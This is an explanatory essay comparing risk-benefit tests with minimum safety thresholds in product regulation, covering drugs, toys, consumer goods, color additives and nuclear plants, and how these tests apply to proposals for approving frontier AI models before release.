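# Weighing Risks Against Benefits or Setting a Safety Minimum: Two Tests for Product Approval and Their Use for Frontier AI

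## Two tests for letting a product onto the market

Regulators use two main tests to decide whether products such as medicines, toys, pesticides and aircraft are safe enough to sell. Under a risk-benefit test, they admit a product if its expected benefits justify its risks. Under a minimum safety threshold, they admit a product only if its risk is below a set limit, whatever its benefits. Drug regulators mostly weigh risks against benefits, many rules for consumer goods set limits, and many regimes combine the two. Since 2023, scientists and officials in the United States have proposed that the government vet powerful AI models as it vets new drugs, often without saying which test they had in mind.

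### Arsenic in a drug and in a toy

US regulators apply both tests to arsenic. Doctors use arsenic trioxide to treat acute promyelocytic leukemia, a blood cancer in which most deaths come within a month of diagnosis. *Acute promyelocytic leukemia current treatment algorithms* (Yilmaz, Kantarjian and Ravandi, 2021) puts the number of new American patients at about 800 a year. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved the drug in 2000. Its prescribing information, Teva's *TRISENOX (arsenic trioxide) injection*, opens with a boxed warning about differentiation syndrome, a potentially fatal reaction to treatment. US toy rules, by contrast, limit the arsenic that may dissolve out of a toy's paint or accessible material to 25 parts per million, one of eight such limits in the Federal Register (2020).

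On one common schedule, a patient receives 0.15 milligrams of intravenous arsenic trioxide per kilogram of body weight each day until remission. For a 70-kilogram adult, that means about 8 milligrams of arsenic a day. A toy that only just met the limit would need about 320 grams of material to release as much.

The FDA can accept this because it considers a drug safe if the firm shows that the benefits outweigh the risks. It uses this standard because all drugs can have adverse effects, as the agency explains in *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). The judgment is specific to each drug and each use. FDA reviewers may accept more risk where patients have no other treatment, and they are likely to accept less where good alternatives exist or where healthy people would take the product. They would not approve a headache pill as toxic as arsenic trioxide. A toy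 maker, by contrast, cannot exceed the arsenic limit no matter how much children enjoy the toy.

Let *B* be a product's expected benefit and *R* its expected harm, measured on a common scale, and let *L* be the limit on harm. A product passes the risk-benefit test if *B* > *R* and the threshold test if *R* ≤ *L*. Because the threshold test ignores benefits, the two can disagree in two ways. If *R* is above *L* but *B* is larger than *R*, the threshold test excludes a product that would do more good than harm, as a toy-style rule would exclude arsenic trioxide. If *R* is below *L* but *B* is smaller than *R*, the threshold test admits a product that does slightly more harm than good, such as a toy that nobody enjoys and that occasionally pinches a finger.

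Using a common scale requires the strong assumption that deaths and conveniences can be measured in the same units, but regulators do use one. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set a benchmark value of about £1 million, in 2001 money, for preventing one death. The HSE also saw faults in using either test alone. It thought regulators with a fixed limit tend to reason from worst cases, so they overestimate risks and buy safety at disproportionate cost, while those who only weigh risks against benefits have no upper bound on the risk they might accept. The HSE therefore combined the two tests. It would rule out an activity whose risk was above an upper limit, unless there were exceptional reasons to allow it. Below that limit, it expected people to tolerate some risk in return for benefits, provided that those responsible kept the risk as low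 as was reasonably practicable. For the risk of death, it suggested an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, but conceded that these limits "rarely bite" because most British industries did much better.

### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator makes a false approval when it admits a product that does more harm than good, and a false rejection when it refuses or delays one that would do more good than harm. The harm of withholding is what people lose while a product is refused, delayed or restricted. A regulator applying a risk-benefit test has to count that loss, but one applying a threshold does not, and so can follow the rule perfectly and still make false rejections.

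The people hurt by a false approval are usually easier to find than those hurt by a false rejection. Once a drug is on sale, firms file reports of adverse events, and each report links a patient to a product. Nobody files a report on patients who died because a drug that could have helped them was never on sale.

The leukemia trials illustrate such a loss. In one trial, 263 patients at low or intermediate risk received a drug derived from vitamin A, together with either arsenic trioxide or a conventional chemotherapy drug. Yilmaz and colleagues report that after 50 months, 99% of the arsenic group were alive, compared with 93% of the chemotherapy group. If a regulator had refused to approve arsenic trioxide, about seven of every 100 such patients would have died within 50 months, and the drug would have saved about six of them. Doctors couldn't have identified those six, because every death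 certificate would have correctly listed leukemia as the cause. If the same gap held for all 800 Americans diagnosed each year, about 48 of each year's patients would die because of the refusal.

We know even the number six only because researchers ran the trial, and they published the 50-month results well over a decade after the FDA's first approval. A drug that a regulator rejects early may never reach such a trial, and then there would be no count.

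The asymmetry has exceptions. A drug that slightly raises the rate of heart attacks also has victims who can't be individually identified, because heart attacks are common anyway. And when patients know of a promising treatment they can't get, both they and the press can see who is going without it. But a regulator who wants to avoid blame generally has more to fear from a false approval.

### Who tests and who decides

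The choice of test determines what counts as safe enough, but not who applies the test or whether they apply it before or after the product goes on sale.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product before going further, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. A drug company, for example, tests a molecule on animals, then on healthy volunteers for basic toxicity, then on patients for safety and effectiveness. It sends the regulator a large dossier and may not sell the drug without the regulator's consent. The regulator can later demand more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

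Carpenter and Ezell insist on combining the two powers because each strengthens the other. A firm that faces a veto has reason to test more than it otherwise would, and to do so in the way the regulator prescribes. Most of the system's cost comes from these tests rather than the decision itself. A company with other drugs in development also has reason to keep the regulator's good opinion, since its future profits depend on the next approval.

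Many regulations have only one of the two parts, or neither. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 required developers of certain AI models to report test results to the government, but no approval decision depended on those results. The European Union's AI Act requires an assessment before certain high-risk systems go into use, to check that they meet set standards. Carpenter and Ezell treat this as a control on entry distinct from approval regulation. Even the FDA requires approval for only some of the products it oversees. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) points out that the agency inspects food producers but that most foods do not need its permission to go on sale.

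Most consumer goods go on sale with a certificate issued by the company itself, or with none. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) writes safety rules for some general-use products and leaves others without any specific federal rule. CPSC's *Business Desktop Reference Guide* says that where a rule exists, the manufacturer or importer issues its own certificate of conformity. If the product later proves dangerous, the remedy is a recall. The process for toys for children of 12 and under is closer to approval, because CPSC's *Toy Safety* says a laboratory accepted by the commission must do much of the testing. But the company still issues the certificate, and no official reviews the toy before it goes on sale.

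A government could in principle pair either test with either procedure. For example, an agency could hold a veto and use it only to enforce a numerical limit. But self-certification suits thresholds better than risk-benefit tests, because a company can measure the arsenic in its paint and an outsider can check the measurement. Few people would trust the same company to certify that its product's benefits outweigh its harms.

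### Where a threshold comes from

Regulators may consider benefits when they set a limit, even if the limit then applies regardless of benefits. The HSE's rules on hazardous substances at work, as they stood in 2001, are an example. For some substances, such as those that cause cancer or occupational asthma, scientists could find no safe level of exposure. An advisory committee that included employers and employees then recommended a maximum limit, taking into account what good practice could achieve and social and economic factors. The proposal went out for public consultation with a cost-benefit assessment. Once the limit was in force, no employer could exceed it, however valuable the work, and employers had to reduce exposure as far below it as was reasonably practicable.

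The risk was weighed mainly against the cost of tighter control. Weighing that cost is a way of weighing benefits, because a limit too strict for a trade to meet would deprive the public of whatever the trade produces.

The HSE based another limit for major industrial sites on a political judgment about one group of plants. It proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people should be considered intolerable if its estimated frequency was above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure came from the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament had discussed reports on the danger there, and ministers had decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements.

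Both tests can therefore take benefits into account, but they differ in when benefits are considered and by whom. An agency's drug reviewers assess benefits afresh for each application, using trial data on that drug. A legislature or committee that sets a threshold may consider benefits only once, in advance, for a whole class of products, with typical products in mind.

The tests also differ in what a company has to prove. A drug company has to prove that its product works and that the good outweighs the harm. A toy company only has to prove that its product is under the limit, not that the toy is any good. If it thinks the limit is too strict for an unusually worthwhile toy, it has to persuade the rule-makers to change the rule for everyone.

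A threshold takes less work to apply, its results are easier to predict, and a persuasive applicant cannot avoid it by arguing well. But it works poorly when products within a class differ widely in their benefits, or when the class changes faster than anyone revises the limit.

### Frontier AI and the drug analogy

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Carpenter and Ezell describe these systems as general in function, expensive to develop, capable of causing harm across society, and open to misuse as well as good use. For example, the same model may help one person debug a payroll program and another break into one.

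Arguments about whether to release such models use some other terms, most of which have a counterpart in medicine. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards are in place. Leukemia doctors give steroids in advance to prevent differentiation syndrome, and the remaining danger is the residual risk. Similarly, an AI company may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model will still answer some of them. Marginal risk is the risk a product adds to what already exists, including the risk from rival products. A model that can help a hacker adds little marginal risk if a competitor's model, already on sale, helps just as much. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task, compared with other available tools. It can be a risk or a benefit, since a model may help both attackers and defenders.

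The drug comparison came up at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific rules. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and a critic of current AI, answered that his first recommendation was a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread deployment. Marcus later described approval regulation with a risk-benefit test, telling Senator Mazie Hirono that a developer should have to make a safety case and say "why the benefits outweigh the harms" to get a license.

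Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also asked at the hearing for an agency to license the most capable models. He wanted specific tests that a model must pass before deployment and independent auditors to check it against stated safety thresholds. This is approval regulation with a minimum safety threshold, so Altman's agency would have to refuse a license to a very useful model that narrowly failed one of the tests, while Marcus's might grant it.

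A month later, Marcus (2023) repeated the idea in writing in *Replies to Senate Queries*, calling for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would balance risks and benefits. He suggested something like clinical trials for large-scale deployments and little more than registration for small research deployments. Other licensing proposals followed, as did objections from libertarian writers. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell complained that the debate relied on vague metaphors, and doubted that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI without considerable changes.

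Three years after the hearing, a White House official used the same analogy. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software, and limited its release to a few partner companies. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that the administration was studying an executive order on future models that might create such vulnerabilities. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that these models would go through a process and be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

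The government was already testing models. Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026) reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements that same week to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. The center had by then completed 40 evaluations, some on models not yet public. The agreements provided the testing that approval regulation requires, and Hassett's remark implied the power it also requires to hold a model back.

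Taken literally, "proven safe" describes a threshold, which is not how the FDA judges drugs. It approved arsenic trioxide, which nobody has ever proved safe in the everyday sense. The draft AI order also had little in common with drug approval, according to a commentary at Tech Policy Press, because AI companies' compliance would have been voluntary. President Trump postponed signing that order over worries that it could weaken America's advantage in AI, and signed another on June 2, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one weeks later* (2026).

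## What product laws say about counting benefits

Most product laws require products to be safe, but the meaning of "safe" varies. A drug is safe if its benefits outweigh its risks, while a lipstick dye must, among other things, never have caused cancer in laboratory rats. The table orders the laws by how much weight they give a product's benefits, from most to least.

| Regime | What the regulator decides | When benefits count |
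|---|---|---|
| US drugs | Whether benefits outweigh risks | In every approval |
| US consumer products | Whether a risk justifies a new rule | In most new rules |
| US chemicals since 2016 | Whether a risk is unreasonable, then how to reduce it | Only in choosing the restriction |
| EU consumer products | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Indirectly, through what the product's use requires |
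| US nuclear plants | Whether the public has adequate protection | Only for safety measures beyond that level |
| US color additives | Whether the color causes cancer | Never, once a test shows cancer |

### Drugs

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938, after a poisonous liquid medicine had killed about 100 people. The act required firms to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. A firm could start selling the drug if the agency didn't object within a set period. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress added a requirement for substantial evidence that the drug works. It also stopped treating the FDA's failure to object as approval. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* prohibits anyone from selling a new drug without an approved application.

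Neither Act told the FDA to weigh benefits against risks. The agency does so because of how it interprets the word "safe". In 2012 Congress amended 21 U.S.C. 355(d) to require the FDA to adopt a "structured risk-benefit assessment framework". Congress wanted the agency to set out its reasoning more consistently, but said the amendment did not alter the criteria for approval.

The framework has five parts. In the first four, FDA reviewers describe the condition, the current treatments, the drug's benefit, and its risks and how to manage them. For each, they record the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. In the fifth, they use all four to decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The framework is qualitative, so reviewers do not have to convert effects such as death and nausea into points and add them up.

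Arsenic trioxide went through two such decisions, one before the framework existed and one after. In 2000 the FDA approved it for patients whose leukemia had come back or had not responded to standard treatment. In 2018 it extended the approval to newly diagnosed adults at low risk, who would take it with tretinoin, the drug derived from vitamin A. Public facts are enough to fill in the five parts for the 2018 decision:

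- **Condition:** a cancer that can kill within weeks.
- **Current treatments:** tretinoin with chemotherapy, which already kept most patients alive.
- **Benefit:** higher survival than with chemotherapy, 99% against 93% in the leukemia trial.
- **Risks and their management:** differentiation syndrome and disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which doctors can watch for and treat.
- **Conclusion:** approval, with a boxed warning.

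The FDA's decisions depended heavily on what other treatments were available. Patients in 2000 had few other options, so the FDA could accept a toxic drug based on a small trial. Patients in 2018 already had a good treatment. If chemotherapy had also kept 99% of them alive, the FDA would have had much less reason to accept the drug's side effects.

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks for the intended patients as a group, so it may refuse a drug that some patients would take if most would gain little and nobody can tell in advance who would gain more. If doctors can identify the patients who would gain more, the agency can approve the drug for them alone. It can also favor a lower dose, or count it in the drug's favor that patients will soon notice whether the drug helps and can stop if it doesn't.

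The FDA sometimes counts harm to people who were never meant to take the drug. For opioid painkillers, it considers misuse, addiction and overdose among patients and among others who obtain the pills. A painkiller could therefore benefit patients who take it as directed and still fail the risk-benefit test.

Even drug law sets a fixed minimum, though it applies to evidence of benefit. A firm must provide substantial evidence of effectiveness, no matter how serious the disease is or how few treatments exist. Suppose early data suggest that a harmless pill has a 40% chance of curing a fatal disease. Its expected benefit far exceeds its risk, but the FDA could not approve it for sale until the firm had better evidence.

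### Consumer products in the United States

US consumer product law only partly fits the usual contrast with drug law. The U.S. Code's *Procedure for consumer product safety rules* requires the CPSC to consider the public's need for a product before it issues a safety rule, as well as the rule's likely effect on the product's usefulness, cost and availability. The CPSC therefore has to consider the harm of withholding a product.

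The commission must also make several findings, which the D.C. Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court, listed. The rule must be reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury. Its benefits must "bear a reasonable relationship to its costs", which is looser than requiring benefits to exceed costs. It must be the least burdensome rule that would adequately reduce the risk. If the industry has adopted a voluntary standard, the commission must find that the standard would not reduce the risk enough or that too few firms would follow it. To ban a product outright, the commission must find that no feasible standard would protect the public.

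These requirements helped defeat a ban on foam insulation. Installers pumped urea-formaldehyde foam into the walls of houses, where it hardened. The foam was fairly cheap, resisted fire and suited existing houses, but it gave off formaldehyde gas. In 1982, after a six-year investigation, the CPSC banned it in homes and schools because it believed the gas irritated the eyes and lungs and could cause cancer. The industry sued, and the Fifth Circuit struck down the ban in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983).

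The CPSC had estimated that living in an insulated home for nine years would raise a person's risk of cancer by up to 51 in a million. It got this figure by feeding two sets of data into a mathematical model. Formaldehyde readings came from 1,164 insulated homes, but in 827 of them the occupants had complained about the foam, so the sample was a poor guide to the average home. The cancer data came from a single experiment, in which 103 of 240 rats developed nasal cancer after breathing air with an average of 14.3 parts per million of formaldehyde, about 180 times the level the commission attributed to insulated homes. The judges accepted that the foam probably raised formaldehyde levels and that the complaints identified a real problem, but not that anyone could calculate such a precise risk from such data.

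For irritation, the Fifth Circuit quoted a formula from earlier cases, under which the CPSC may issue a rule if the severity of an injury, multiplied by its likelihood, "offsets the harm the regulation imposes upon manufacturers and consumers". The court did not need this passage to reach its result, because the commission had conceded that the ban depended on both findings and the cancer finding had already failed. But the formula is in effect a risk-benefit test, since it weighs one homeowner's persistent cough against another's loss of access to cheap insulation. In the court's view, the commission could not make that comparison because it had not shown how likely the cough was at the levels found in most homes.

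The CPSC and the FDA therefore make much the same comparison, but the burden of proof is reversed. A drug company has to show that a drug's benefits exceed its risks before selling it, whereas the CPSC has to show that a product's risks are bad enough to justify stopping its sale. When the evidence is too thin to tell, a new drug can't be sold, but a product such as foam insulation stays on the market.

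Congress has exempted some consumer rules from this procedure, and those rules look more like the familiar thresholds. The U.S. Code's *Special packaging standards* let the CPSC require child-resistant packaging without comparing costs with benefits. The CPSC also did not have to justify the cost of the arsenic limit for toys, because the limit comes from an industry standard that Congress made mandatory in 2008.

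### Consumer products in the European Union

European law is closer to the usual contrast. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) covers consumer products that have no specific safety rules and fills gaps in the rules for those that do. It excludes medicines and food. According to official European Union guidelines, it applied from 13 December 2024.

Under the regulation, firms may sell only safe products. A product is safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk or "only the minimum risks compatible with the product's use". Any remaining risk must also be acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection for consumers.

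A kitchen knife can be safe in the legal sense even though it can cut a finger, because a knife that couldn't would be no good for chopping onions. The same reasoning doesn't excuse a handle that snaps under pressure, because chopping onions doesn't require one. A product's purpose helps to decide which risks are unavoidable, but an unusually good knife gets no extra allowance for a bad handle.

The regulation lists factors for officials to consider, including the product's design, its warnings, its effect on other products, the likelihood that children will use it, and whether someone might mistake it for food. The list does not include benefits. Because the list is not exhaustive and the word "acceptable" is loose, officials might consider a product's usefulness, but they don't have to. They also cannot call a product dangerous merely because a safer one is available, whereas FDA reviewers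 must always consider the alternatives.

No single number defines acceptable risk. Many of the detailed limits are in European technical standards. If a product meets the relevant standard, officials presume it is safe with respect to the risks that standard covers, but they can still act if evidence shows it is dangerous. Manufacturers do their own risk analysis before selling, and most such products don't need official approval.

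The regulation also treats uncertainty differently than the American law does. Officials must take account of the precautionary principle, which allows a regulator to act against a possible danger before the science is settled. A European regulator with the CPSC's imperfect evidence about foam would probably have found a ban easier to defend.

The European Union has had an emergency procedure since May 2026. If a crisis makes it hard for manufacturers to use the normal European standards, officials can presume that certain crisis-relevant goods are safe if they meet national requirements or other suitable standards. This makes it easier to supply urgently needed goods without changing the definition of a safe product. Medical devices have their own EU law, which requires weighing risks against benefits, and the AI Act copies some of that law's wording.

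### Colors that cause cancer

The strictest American rule applies to color additives, the dyes in food, drugs and cosmetics. Under the Delaney clause of the Color Additive Amendments of 1960, the FDA may not approve a color if appropriate tests show that it causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk.

In 1986 the FDA tried to make an exception for two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19. Both had caused cancer in laboratory animals, but a panel of government scientists estimated that a person's lifetime risk was at most 1 in 19 billion from the orange dye and 1 in 9 million from the red. The FDA argued that it could ignore risks this small, and suggested 1 in a million as a general cutoff. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial but held, "with some reluctance", that Congress had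 allowed no exception.

The judges cited an estimate that eating one peanut containing the permitted amount of a natural mold toxin every 250 days carries a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million. The red dye's estimated risk was one-ninth of that. The foam insulation's highest estimated cancer risk was almost a million times that of Orange No. 17, yet a court overturned the federal ban on the foam while the dye stayed banned. The CPSC had to justify its ban, while the FDA's ban followed automatically from the animal tests.

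The D.C. Circuit found several possible reasons in the 1960 debates why Congress would want such a rigid rule. Members were alarmed about cancer, and the health secretary, Arthur Flemming, had told them that nobody knew how to find a safe dose of a substance that caused it. They also saw little value in colors, which Delaney said had "no value at all, except so-called eye appeal". And if the science changed, Congress could change the law. Legislators had, in effect, already weighed the benefits of cancer-causing colors and decided that the public didn't need them.

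That judgment is reasonable for lipstick, but the rule can make even lipstick more dangerous. The FDA applies a more flexible standard to dyes that are harmful in other ways, taking the dose into account. A manufacturer who can't use a dye with a cancer risk of 1 in 20 million might switch to a poisonous dye with a risk of 1 in 10 million. The judges called this "a clear loss for safety" and found no sign that anyone had pointed it out to Congress.

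The cosmetics industry warned that a similar clause for food additives would have much worse effects if courts read it as strictly, because by the 1980s researchers had linked vitamins C and D, calcium and protein to cancer in animals. The court replied that food law has an exception for ingredients that experts generally recognize as safe, and that Congress could not have thought the loss of basic foods trivial. In 1996, Congress loosened the food clause so that it no longer covered pesticide residues.

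The FDA still applies the clause to color additives. In January 2025 it withdrew permission to use Red No. 3 in food and drugs taken by mouth because the dye had caused cancer in male rats, although the agency said that the mechanism behind those cancers does not occur in humans. It had banned the dye from cosmetics in 1990.

### Adequate protection from nuclear plants

The Atomic Energy Act sets a less rigid minimum. It requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure that nuclear plants provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. The Act also lets the NRC demand further safety measures.

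In 1985 the NRC issued a rule on backfitting, which means ordering changes to a plant that already has a license. The rule generally allowed such an order only if the extra safety justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that the commission could never consider costs. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the NRC must ignore economic costs when it defines adequate protection and when it applies that standard to a particular plant. The court allowed a strict cost-benefit analysis for safety measures beyond adequate protection. It vacated the rule because the commission had read it as letting the agency consider costs when defining adequate protection.

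The adequate protection standard excludes benefits as well as costs. The court relied on a 1973 decision about the Maine Yankee plant, in which the NRC's predecessor refused to balance a plant's risks against the public's need for power, reasoning that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed". In Britain, the committee that recommended limits on hazardous substances at work did consider social and economic factors, which American nuclear regulators are not supposed to consider even when they set the safety minimum.

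The D.C. Circuit said that the adequacy standard permits some risk, just as people call driving safe even though it sometimes kills them. But people accept the risk of driving because they want to get somewhere, and it is hard to see how a regulator could judge a nuclear risk acceptable without considering the electricity at all. The ruling can't keep commissioners from thinking about the electricity, even though it bars the NRC from giving it as a reason.

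The NRC amended its rule in 1988. The agency says the new version keeps economic costs out of any decision that ensures, defines or redefines adequate protection. A court upheld the amended rule.

### Laws that changed sides

Congress has moved chemicals toward a threshold and nuclear power toward weighing.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict chemicals that posed an unreasonable risk. In practice, the EPA had to weigh a chemical's risks against the cost of restricting it and choose the least burdensome restriction that gave adequate protection. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit, which had rejected the foam ban eight years earlier, overturned most of an EPA ban on asbestos because the agency had not done this properly.

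Since Congress amended the law in 2016, the EPA has had to decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering costs or other factors unrelated to risk. A chemical's benefits can therefore no longer make its risk count as reasonable. If the risk is unreasonable, the agency must restrict the chemical enough to remove that unreasonable risk. It must consider the chemical's uses and the economic effects when it chooses among restrictions, so benefits can lead to a milder one. The EPA can also temporarily exempt a critical use that has no safer practical alternative.

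For nuclear power, by contrast, Congress worried that regulation would be too restrictive. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to regulate efficiently and not to unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The commission also had to revise its mission statement to reflect those benefits, according to the National Law Review's *White House Publishes Executive Orders Aimed at Accelerating Nuclear Energy*.

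President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the NRC to consider the benefits of nuclear power to economic and national security when licensing reactors, in addition to safety, health and the environment. In the order, Trump accused the commission of guarding against remote risks while ignoring the harm of withholding nuclear power. If a regulator blocks a reactor, people may instead get their electricity from a source that pollutes the air, which also carries health risks.

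Neither measure repealed the adequate-protection requirement, and the order requires officials to carry it out consistently with existing law. Under the 1987 ruling, the NRC therefore could not license a reactor that failed to provide adequate protection, even if the country badly needed power. It has more freedom to consider benefits when deciding on extra safety measures or how quickly to process an application. The order set an 18-month limit for deciding on a new reactor, which addresses the losses from delay without formally changing how safe the reactor must be.

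In one respect, the order favored a threshold over weighing. American nuclear regulators have long required plants to keep radiation doses as low as is reasonably achievable, even when the doses are already below the legal limit. Deciding what is reasonable requires comparing the benefit of a lower dose with the cost of achieving it. The order directed the NRC to reconsider this principle and to consider adopting fixed radiation limits instead. Under fixed limits alone, a plant that met them would have no duty to reduce doses further. Counting the benefits of nuclear power is a form of weighing, while dropping the duty to go below the limit leaves only a threshold, but both make reactors easier to build.

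The NRC has since begun to rewrite its rules, and in March 2026 it adopted an optional new route for licensing reactors. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) points out that the final rule omits the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" and drops a proposed duty to keep the public's radiation doses to that level. Plants still need a program to control radioactive releases, and the NRC said its existing radiation standards were sufficient. Applicants on this route rely more on numerical estimates of accident risk.

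In October 2026 the commission allowed applicants to reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that opponents feared lower safety standards, and that the commission responded by adding a passage confirming that the standards had not changed. Bradley Crowell, a member of the commission, told Congress in May that it had lost its most experienced staff and that those who remained might be asked to do more than they could.

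Two more rules came in November. One set strict timetables for hearings in which opponents contest a license. It applies to proceedings announced from December 3, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. The other narrows the work of the NRC's independent committee of reactor safety experts and is due to take effect in February 2027 unless it draws significant objections. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* reports that the committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and would no longer automatically review license renewals.

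## Mathematical models of when to approve and when to wait

When a regulator decides whether to approve a product, nobody knows for certain that it will do more good than harm. Product laws specify what officials should consider, but rarely how sure they have to be. Economists and statisticians have tried to work that out, first for drugs and more recently for advanced AI.

### How sure a regulator has to be

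Suppose a product works with probability *p*. If it works, the public gains *G*. If it doesn't, the public loses *L*. (Here *L* is a loss, not a limit.) Refusing the product brings no gain and no loss, so a regulator who cares about the expected result should approve when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

This is the risk-benefit test with the uncertainty written in: *pG* is the expected benefit and (1 − *p*)*L* the expected harm.

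For a drug that treats a fatal disease, with *L* = 20 and *G* = 100, the cutoff is 20/120, or about 0.17, so the regulator should approve the drug even if it will probably fail. For a headache pill with the same *L* but *G* = 2, the cutoff is 20/22, or about 0.91. The two products are equally dangerous if they fail, but the pill needs far stronger evidence because its benefit is much smaller.

Now suppose a law sets one floor for both and forbids approval when *p* is below 0.9. Because *L* is 20 in both cases, this caps expected harm at 2, which makes it a minimum safety threshold. For headache pills the floor is nearly perfect. It allows a few pills with *p* between 0.90 and 0.91, but the worst of them has an expected loss of only 0.2. For the drug the floor works badly. If *p* is 0.5, approval has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40, which the public loses because the law forbids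 approval.

The loss from a misplaced floor grows with the square of its distance from the right cutoff. If the products that firms submit have values of *p* spread evenly from 0 to 1, using a floor *f* instead of the right cutoff *c* loses an average of ½(*L* + *G*)(*f* − *c*)² per product. For the cancer drugs, the loss is about 32 of the 42 units that a perfect regulator could have secured. For the headache pills, it is less than a thousandth of a unit. A single floor therefore loses little when the products in a class are similar, but much more when the class mixes products as different as these.

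### Error rates that depend on the disease

Drug approval also has a uniform minimum standard. By convention, a trial should give an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing, whether the drug is for diabetes or pancreatic cancer. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what this limit would be if regulators set it separately for each disease. They got 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the conventional limit, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, stricter than the convention.

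Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in a working paper with the same title. They measured harm per patient on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is death. They set the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects at 0.07, a figure taken from national data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. They set the harm of rejecting a drug that works at the severity of the disease, which they calculated by adding deaths to years lived with disability (weighted by how disabling the condition is) and dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. They also counted harm from the trial, since participants suffer side effects if the drug is useless, and each extra participant delays the drug for everyone else if it works. They then chose the trial size and the passing mark together to minimize total expected harm.

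The approval rule uses the same inequality as before, with 0.07 as the loss and the severity of the disease as the gain. Regulators should approve a pancreatic cancer drug if, after the trial, the chance that it works is above 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71), or about 9%. For prostate cancer the cutoff is about 58%. The table gives some of the 2015 results.

| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
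|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Leukemia | 0.21 | 1,724 | 6.4% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 2,447 | 1.1% |

These results don't all favor laxer approval. A conventional trial with a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works would need 1,345 patients in each half, and most of the trials in the table are larger. Nearly all of them would detect a working drug about 98% of the time. For common, milder diseases, Montazerhodjat and Lo would have regulators wait longer and make fewer mistakes of both kinds. The pancreatic cancer trial would also be hard to run, because it needs 2,054 people, about one in 11 Americans with the disease by the authors' count.

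The best error rate for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on a few assumptions, including that a new drug has an even chance of working. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that if the chance is 60%, the best rate rises to 51.2%, so more than half of ineffective drugs would be approved.

An even more important assumption is that rejecting a working drug does harm equal to the full severity of the disease. This in effect treats the drug as a cure, which few cancer drugs are. If a drug removed only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the same formulas would give a best error rate of about 3.5%, not far from the convention. The model also assumes the same harm from side effects for every disease, although cancer drugs are often more toxic than most. The ranking of diseases looks sound, but 27.9% is closer to an upper bound for a drug that cures than to a rule for the drugs companies usually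 submit.

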